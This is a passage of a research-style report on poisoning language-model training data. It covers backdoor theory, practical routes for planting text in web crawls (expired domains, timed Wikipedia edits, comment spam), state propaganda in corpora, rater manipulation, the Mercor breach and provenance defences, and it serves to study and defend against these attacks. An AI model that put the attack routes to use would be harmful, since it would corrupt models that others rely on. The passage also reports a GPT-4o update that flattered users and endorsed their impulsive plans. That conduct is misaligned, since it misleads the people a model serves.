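No theorem yet explains why about 250 documents were enough at every model size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, by Halder and colleagues, concerns a different quantity, the overall loss of quality on clean text when a share ε of the training data is corrupted. In experiments, this loss grew roughly as a non-integer power of ε.

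This is surprising because simple theory predicts an exponent of two. A well-trained model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the loss should rise with ε². Halder and colleagues get other exponents by analysing a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The training procedure limits the influence of extreme examples, and a looser limit preserves more information but also gives poison more influence.

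With the best choice of limit, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. It is q/(q + 2) when clean data are scarce and 2 − 2/q when they are plentiful, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so poisoning a hundredth as much of the data reduces the damage tenfold when clean data are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. The damage falls faster in the second case because plentiful clean data dilute a poisoned example that could otherwise dominate whatever it affects.

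In both cases the damage depends on the poisoned share, so doing the same general damage to a model trained on ten times the data takes ten times as much poisoned data. The near-constant count concerns triggers, so this result neither supports nor contradicts it. A trigger that appears in no clean text resembles the case of scarce data, but Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

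Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, try to explain the count directly. They solve a model with a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two groups. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one group by a distance α, the strength of the trigger, and gives those points the wrong label. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the data, the strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, the strength scales as π^(−1/4). With a learned feature, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the data needs a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times.

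Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the results on language models, which is only loosely true. Learning features makes small doses more effective, but success still depends on πα⁴. If the trigger's strength stays the same, the attacker has to keep the poisoned fraction constant, so the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the dataset. The theory would give a near-constant number only if the trigger became stronger as the dataset grew, which did not happen in the pretraining experiments.

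*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews an older guarantee for linear classifiers, in which the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. That number can be very large, because it grows with the number of input features divided by the error the attacker will accept. With 1,000 features and an error of 1%, it is on the order of 100,000. The paper also proves that one poisoned example can be enough in linear models and some simple neural networks. A backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples is therefore mathematically possible, but these proofs don't show what that number would be for a language model, or whether a fixed number would also be enough to change a model's values.

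## Measurements of the open web: does planted text reach training sets?

In the training experiments, researchers put the poisoned text into the dataset themselves. An outsider has to publish it where a crawler will find it and then hope it survives the developer's filters. Researchers have measured how often text planted this way would reach a training set, and several groups may already be trying it.

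### Expired domains and timed edits

The first measurements mostly concerned images. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep their publishers from distributing the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those sites' domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone can buy them. The buyer can then put a different picture at an address the dataset's publisher has already approved.

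Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

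Their second method applies directly to language models. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot process covers articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach each one, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker could get false edits into a snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

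They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no such signs in LAION-400M.

They proposed addressing expired domains by publishing a hash of every image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. Six datasets adopted this, four from LAION and two from the Conceptual Captions series. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. Two older face datasets did include them, but nearly all the download scripts in use did not check the hashes.

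Checking hashes also discards data. Of the 3.3 million images in one of the Conceptual Captions datasets, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably just been resized or compressed again. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested randomising the order in which the snapshot captures articles, or holding the snapshot back for a day while editors' corrections come in. Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

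Carlini and colleagues concede that hashes don't help with a crawl of the whole web, because there is no earlier trusted version to compare it with.

### From a comment box to the corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues asked whether an outsider could reach this much larger part through comment sections, which let strangers add text to other people's pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

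P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, short questions and answers of about 37 words. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, are not in English, or score low on quality, kept 5.5% of the remainder. The result is

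0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of attempts. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the pretraining experiments, would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only comment sections that don't require an account would have to go through more than 800,000 pages, which is still feasible with automated software.

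The filters assess each page as a whole, so a comment's survival depends mainly on the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not improve significantly. Planted comments are a problem for any check of origin that relies on domain names. A developer may have good reason to trust a newspaper's site, but the newspaper didn't write the comments under its articles. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or filtering them separately.

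The estimate may be too high, because the researchers tested posting only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common platform. On real sites, spam filters and moderators would remove some comments. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters, which could keep more or less than Dolma 3's.

The figure of 250 documents may also be too low for comments. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a planted comment has perhaps 50. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the experiment, and would have to try to plant comments on about 6.5 million pages.

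Graf and colleagues found that planting text through advertisements doesn't work, although it looks like an easier route because ad networks will place a stranger's content on thousands of pages for a fee. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ads appeared in separate frames, whose text doesn't become part of the page. About 6% of the slots did put text into the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it.

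Rewriting web pages with a language model before training defends well against the gibberish backdoor but poorly against slanted opinion, as does rewriting fine-tuning examples. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them, while claims that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%. On pages that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived 6.7% of the time and the answer 70%.

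### Whether planted opinions last

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. They showed each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the two companies' names were swapped, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the statement the attacker favoured. The table shows how much this rate differed from that of a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

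| Model size (parameters) | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted every model by about the same amount, but fine-tuning on clean example answers removed more of the shift in the larger ones. With a hundredth of the poison, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points, of which 2.3 remained after fine-tuning. Each comparison between companies had only 20 test items, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

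This is encouraging for developers, but Zhang and colleagues, who also used 0.1% of the data, planted preferences that lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also set these doses themselves, and comment spam might never reach them. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, their lowest dose of 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or about three million comments. At the measured rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to try to post on more than two billion pages. Comment spam is therefore not a realistic way to shift a model's preferences if the shift depends on the poisoned share of the whole corpus. It is more plausible if the shift depends on the poisoned share of the text on a particular topic, as the experiments with false facts suggest, and the topic is obscure.

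### The Pravda network

To show that someone has poisoned a model through the web, an investigator needs evidence that the person meant to influence models, that their text got into training data, and that it changed a model's behaviour. In the four cases below, no one outside the campaign has shown all three.

| Case | Intent to influence models | Inclusion in training data | Effect on a model |
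|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probable, inferred from its output and readership | Found in Common Crawl, with signs of use in models | Chatbots repeat and cite it, but live search may explain this |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | Not shown | Shown in a public corpus, and probable in commercial models | Shown in an experiment, and probable in commercial models |
| DeepSeek R1 | Stated by the hacker | Claimed by the hacker | Claimed by the hacker |
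| Activists | Stated openly | Not shown | Not shown |

Pravda is a network of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and publish nothing original. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites collect articles from Russian state media and posts by pro-Kremlin influencers. They published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one site's homepage had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day when The Decoder checked.

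Publishing so much for so few readers suggests that the intended audience is software. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called this tactic "LLM grooming", and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of certain models. That inference is reasonable but not proven, because a contractor might also publish millions of articles that few people read in order to justify its budget with impressive figures.

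DFRLab found the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, along with signs that models had ingested them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link can make a site look more credible, but it doesn't put the site's text into a training set.

Developers also filter Common Crawl before using it, so finding an article there doesn't show that any particular model trained on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda and believe they are the first to do so. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, which leaves Russian web text on those subjects one-sided. Their filter is also a deliberate choice about which views the model learns, but they disclosed it and gave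 their reasons.

### Two audits with different answers

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33.55% of their responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

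*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, for publishing neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own results also varied with the choice of question. Three of their questions were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and no answers to those questions linked to a Pravda site. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 of the 34 links to Pravda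 sites, and five about details found only in Pravda stories produced the other 20.

But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Each question produced 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five questions produced 160. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those 160, the rate would be 13%, still far below 33%. The rest of the gap must come from the scoring, the chatbots, NewsGuard's other questions, or changes that companies made to their chatbots between the two audits. The chatbots in the later audit did differ from one another. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, and Copilot supplied almost all the links. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the later audit left out, but it didn't publish separate results for each chatbot.

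Neither audit's figures show whether a false answer came from training data or from live search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while composing its answer. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search, despite the article's headline. A link to a Pravda article is evidence that the chatbot found the page, which it could do without having been trained on Pravda's text. To test the training data, an auditor would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing.

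Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations. An author at Lawfare describes how a false story can exploit a data void once it has spread through enough fringe sites. When a propagandist invents an event, almost nobody else writes about it. A data void helps explain why the tactic works, but it doesn't show whether anyone used it deliberately.

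### State media in training data

The evidence that text reached training sets and affected models is much better for Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with those articles. They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the name.

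Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere, so a developer who blocked official domains would have missed most of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media by web address in another public corpus, FineWeb-2, and found that they supplied only 0.2% of its Chinese pages. That is about an eighth of the share Waight and colleagues found by comparing text, which also suggests that filtering by address misses most copies, though the two studies also used different corpora and definitions.

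Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on this material by giving the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that they trained on the material, even though the companies don't publish their training data. An auditor could use the same test for other suspected text if its wording is distinctive and appears often enough for a model to memorise it.

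Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, followed by standard post-training in English, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text and other state-controlled news on the same topics also shifted the answers, but less. The smaller effect of the other news suggests that the government's script had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news in general.

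The shift survived post-training, whereas most of the preference for Boeing faded. One possible reason is that the post-training was in English and did little to change the model's behaviour in Chinese. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text before, so there was little earlier training to counteract the articles.

Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, all translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media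 control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. These comparisons are correlations, and the pattern could also arise if ordinary people writing in a country's language view its government more favourably than foreigners do.

Li and colleagues found that the mix of sources in web crawls can change without any campaign to plant text. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with government-controlled outlets. In English web crawls, the government-controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages, so controlled outlets' share of the crawl rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The 93% depends on labels from 2025, when the database Li and colleagues used reclassified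 the US agency behind Voice of America as state-controlled. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

Smaller languages are much more exposed. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and controlled outlets account for more than half of those. Li and colleagues tested the influence of such articles by giving them to models as context for questions about disputed territories. In half of the 16 set-ups, the models' answers then agreed less often with Wikipedia. This shows an effect through retrieval, but the experiment did not test whether training on the articles has one.

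Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models indirectly and unintentionally. The articles are deliberate attempts to persuade people, not to change a model, so they don't meet the definition of data poisoning used here. Models can end up with the same slant either way, and an inspector couldn't tell from the text alone whether its author meant to influence people or models.

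### A hacker's claim and an open protest

In the DeepSeek case, the hacker Pliny the Liberator deliberately put text in code repositories to influence models trained on it, but it is uncertain whether the text weakened R1's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as proof that attacks on training data are already happening, though their only evidence that the text had this effect is the hacker's own account. If that account is accurate, this is the only one of the four cases in which an outsider set out to change a commercial model through its training data and succeeded.

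Two other explanations need ruling out. A chatbot with live search could have read the text online, and a prompt that breaks a model's safeguards may work even if the model never saw it in training. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so outsiders could test both explanations by running the model without search, comparing the planted phrases with similar unpublished ones, and repeating the test on a model trained before the text went online.

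TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing movement of activists who openly want to make future models less useful by feeding them corrupted material. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, this protest against AI is sabotage rather than subversion. Nobody has shown that the material reached a training set or harmed a model. If Halder and colleagues are right that general damage depends on the poisoned share of all the data, the activists would need a great deal of corrupted material.

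## Reports from annotation work: who writes and rates the data

Example answers and ratings usually reach a training set because developers pay people to produce them for training, whereas text that outsiders plant on the web may never reach one. Developers publish little about these workers, so most public information about them comes from journalists, company statements and lawsuits.

### How developers buy answers and ratings

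Developers buy much of this work from firms that recruit and manage the workers. One of the best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco marketplace that matches engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists with AI developers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from a financial document that The Information reported on. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, with about 91% coming from developers of foundation models and roughly two thirds going to contractors. At $45 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for about nine million hours of work in six months.

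A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows one of these contractors, who uses the name Katya because she fears reprisals. Crossing Hurdles advertised the job at $45 an hour or more, and its link led her to Mercor. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera. Mercor required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training or for what purpose.

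The project ended within days. Her next one began 45 minutes after she received the offer. Her task was to rate conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Such rapid turnover gives a supplier little time to learn how a particular rater usually judges. It also splits the record of where the data came from, since the supplier knows who the worker is and the developer knows what the data are for.

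One supplier can serve many competing developers, so one dishonest group of workers could influence several models. The customers are also in more than one country. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Developers also get data from people who weren't hired to produce it. They collect ratings from their own users, and some buy logs from other companies' apps. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), records of a user's behavior can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each in China. Models also do a growing share of the rating, and using a biased model as the rater affects every pair in the dataset.

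### Checks, and how workers get around them

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual quality checks. Experts or AI systems review a sample of the work, managers slip in questions with known answers, and software measures how often raters agree. Background checks and interviews help establish who holds an account, but not whether that person, another person or an AI wrote the answers.

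In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to better-paid specialists.

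Better-paid projects have also had problems with data quality. In June 2025 Inc. magazine reported that, according to internal Scale AI documents, some contractors on a project for Google had submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text. Scale replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The Chinese feature on data companies reports that developers have blacklisted suppliers over messy data, and repeats an unconfirmed claim that some suppliers pay experts to endorse machine-written material as their own.

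The workers' apparent motive in all these cases was money, and nobody has shown that any of them wanted to change a model's values. Even so, when workers submit machine-written answers as their own, the record of the data's origin wrongly lists a person instead of the model that wrote them.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the likely origin to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building the library. Attackers probably stole credentials through Trivy and used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. The versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They searched each machine they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords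 and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have about four terabytes. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) breaks the claimed data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the samples posted online included what looked like Slack messages and internal tickets. Reports that the intruder also took customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

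Mercor (2026) reported in June that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million registered experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers run projects on their own platforms. Neither Mercor, which has an interest in the breach appearing small, nor Lapsus$, which has an interest in it appearing large, has published enough for outsiders to determine its extent.

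Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a WIRED report that OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's training data. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to contradict Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

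Nobody has shown that the intruders altered any training data. Mercor has publicly described access and downloads, but it has not reported changes to project files or said that investigators checked for them. The intruders' known behaviour fits extortion, which only requires copying data.

Mercor has not published what the stolen credentials allowed, so it is unclear whether the attackers could have changed anything. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes that Mercor's projects can run in Slack, Airtable and Notion. People with editing rights in these tools can rewrite instructions or answers. If Mercor had recorded a hash of every project file before 24 March, it could compare the files with those hashes and report the result. LiteLLM did much the same for its software, checking recent releases against the original source code and publishing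 their hashes.

Reading the data doesn't change it, but could help someone who plans to change it later. The attack by Shi and colleagues on preference data worked because they could see every pair and choose the most influential ones. A thief who has the rating criteria would also know what kind of answer passes review. If the gang has the passports and interview recordings it claims to have, it holds much of what an impostor would need to pass an identity check and open accounts as several different experts.

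### Ratings from users and the public

A manipulator can also rate answers without being hired. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that anonymity gives little protection, because they could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. Once they could do this, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank in a simulation of the site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, needed only hundreds of votes, because each vote slightly shifts every model's score, including those of models not in the comparison.

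Both groups manipulated rankings, not models. But the site has released some of its votes as preference data, which anyone may train on. Training on votes that someone cast to promote one company's model can teach a new model to prefer that model's style of answer.

Honest ratings can shift a model too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it.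 Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway.

No attacker took part, and as far as anyone knows the ratings were genuine, so they would have passed checks of identity and origin. OpenAI caused the damage by how much weight it chose to give them, so a record of the data would have been incomplete without that weight. An organised group would struggle to outvote ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users on a common subject, but it would have a better chance on a subject few people ask about or in a language few users write.

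### Telling a dishonest rater from an honest one

Most quality checks look for carelessness. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater judges each pair either carefully or by tossing a coin. Suppose an expert agrees with a careful rater on 75% of pairs and with a coin-tosser on 50%. A manager would need to compare the rater's judgments with the expert's on about 40 pairs to have a 5% chance of mistaking either kind of rater for the other.

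Liu and colleagues propose instead checking whether raters give the same answer when they see the same pair again. If careful raters always did, five repeated pairs would be enough to tell them from raters who answer by coin toss, who would match all five only 3% of the time. This check also avoids penalising people for holding unusual views.

Real raters are much less consistent than that. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in a fifth of cases. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of judgements on equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points,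 though the dataset had only three equivalent pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't express a preference, because people who have no opinion answer anyway or make one up on the spot.

The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient, rating requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

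The 18.6% matters for verification mainly because nobody altered a label to get it. Whoever chooses the rule for dropping raters can change what a model learns about harm from the data, and can cite quality control as the reason.

Consistency checks may even help a manipulator. Someone who follows a fixed rule, such as always preferring the answer that flatters a certain government, will be more consistent than most honest raters and will pass the checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a similar problem can arise innocently, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes every consistency test while measuring something other than what the developer intended. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

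A consistent bias on one subject is a better sign of manipulation. Suppose honest raters choose the answer favourable to that government 40% of the time and a dishonest one does so 60% of the time. A test that catches the dishonest rater 95% of the time, and wrongly flags only one honest rater in a thousand, needs about 135 judgements on that subject. If a rater sees one such pair a day, most jobs would end before the rater had made that many. Some honest people also sincerely prefer those answers 60% of the time, and the test can't distinguish them from dishonest raters.

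Randomly assigning several raters to each pair protects against collusion when honest raters mostly agree. If 5% of raters collude and three people judge each pair, colluders form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. But on a question that divides honest raters evenly, a single colluder raises the chance of the favoured verdict from 50% to 75%. The protection is therefore weakest on contested questions of value, where a manipulator has the most to gain. Liu and colleagues also cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. In a set of 100,000 pairs, the thousand or so well-chosen flips that could reverse one value would be mixed in with about 20,000 doubtful labels.

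Liu and colleagues also study how to pay raters. As the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Both schemes discourage laziness, but they explicitly don't assume bad intent. A rater bribed by an outsider could work carefully, pass the checks and collect both the pay and the bribe.

### What a signed record could cover

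An attestation, a signed statement about how data was produced, could cover much of what these cases leave uncertain. Most of the useful entries in it would also reveal something about the worker.

| Entry in the record | What an investigator could learn | Cost to the rater's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Which labels came from one person, and whether one person ran several accounts | High if documents leak, since nobody can change their face |
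| Version of the instructions | Whether a slant came from the rater or from the client | Almost none |
| Time spent on each judgement | Whether someone submitted work in bulk | Moderate, since it exposes working habits |
| Edits and pasted text | Whether a model wrote the answer, or a reviewer changed it | High, since it requires software that watches the worker |
| Rules for dropping raters or pairs | How filtering changed the result | None if the record omits names |

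PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports at least seven class actions since the breach. The contractors suing allege that Mercor monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, and that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots. Mercor denies the allegations. Even if the lawsuits fail, a supplier that collects more evidence about its workers has more data that an intruder could steal.

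The first entries to require are therefore the instructions and filtering rules, which reveal almost nothing about any individual and would have been useful in several of the cases above. To record identity, a supplier could check each worker's documents once, delete the copies and assign the worker a number that stays the same across projects. The developer would see only the numbers, and the supplier would disclose a name only if an investigation found a suspicious pattern. This protects workers imperfectly, because a long series of judgements about immigration or religion reveals a good deal about the person who made them, and an acquaintance might recognise that person. It also relies on the supplier's honesty, since a supplier that wanted to deliver slanted labels could sign for workers who don't exist.

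## Software supply-chain defences applied to training data

Programmers build most software from packages that strangers wrote, so they have had to develop ways to show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The same tools work on datasets, where they provide strong evidence of identity, some evidence of origin and completeness, and very little evidence of intent.

### What each defence proves

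A matching hash shows that two files are identical. Ordinary hashing reads a file from start to finish, which is slow for large files. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any block changes the root. Many machines can share the work, and if one document in a billion changes, only about 30 hashes need recomputing.

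The computing time needed to hash training data is not a serious obstacle. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that speed, one processor would take two weeks to hash a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, at four bytes each. A thousand processors working on separate branches of a hash tree would need about 20 minutes.

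A digital signature on a file shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves who made the claim, not that it is true. Users decide which signers to trust, and can stop trusting one they catch lying.

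Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes how the signer logs in through an existing account, receives a certificate that soon expires, and signs the file. A transparency log, a public record that only allows additions, then stores the signature. The log is a hash tree, so its operator can't change an old entry without being detected. The log doesn't stop someone with a stolen account from signing, but it lets the account's owner discover the forgery.

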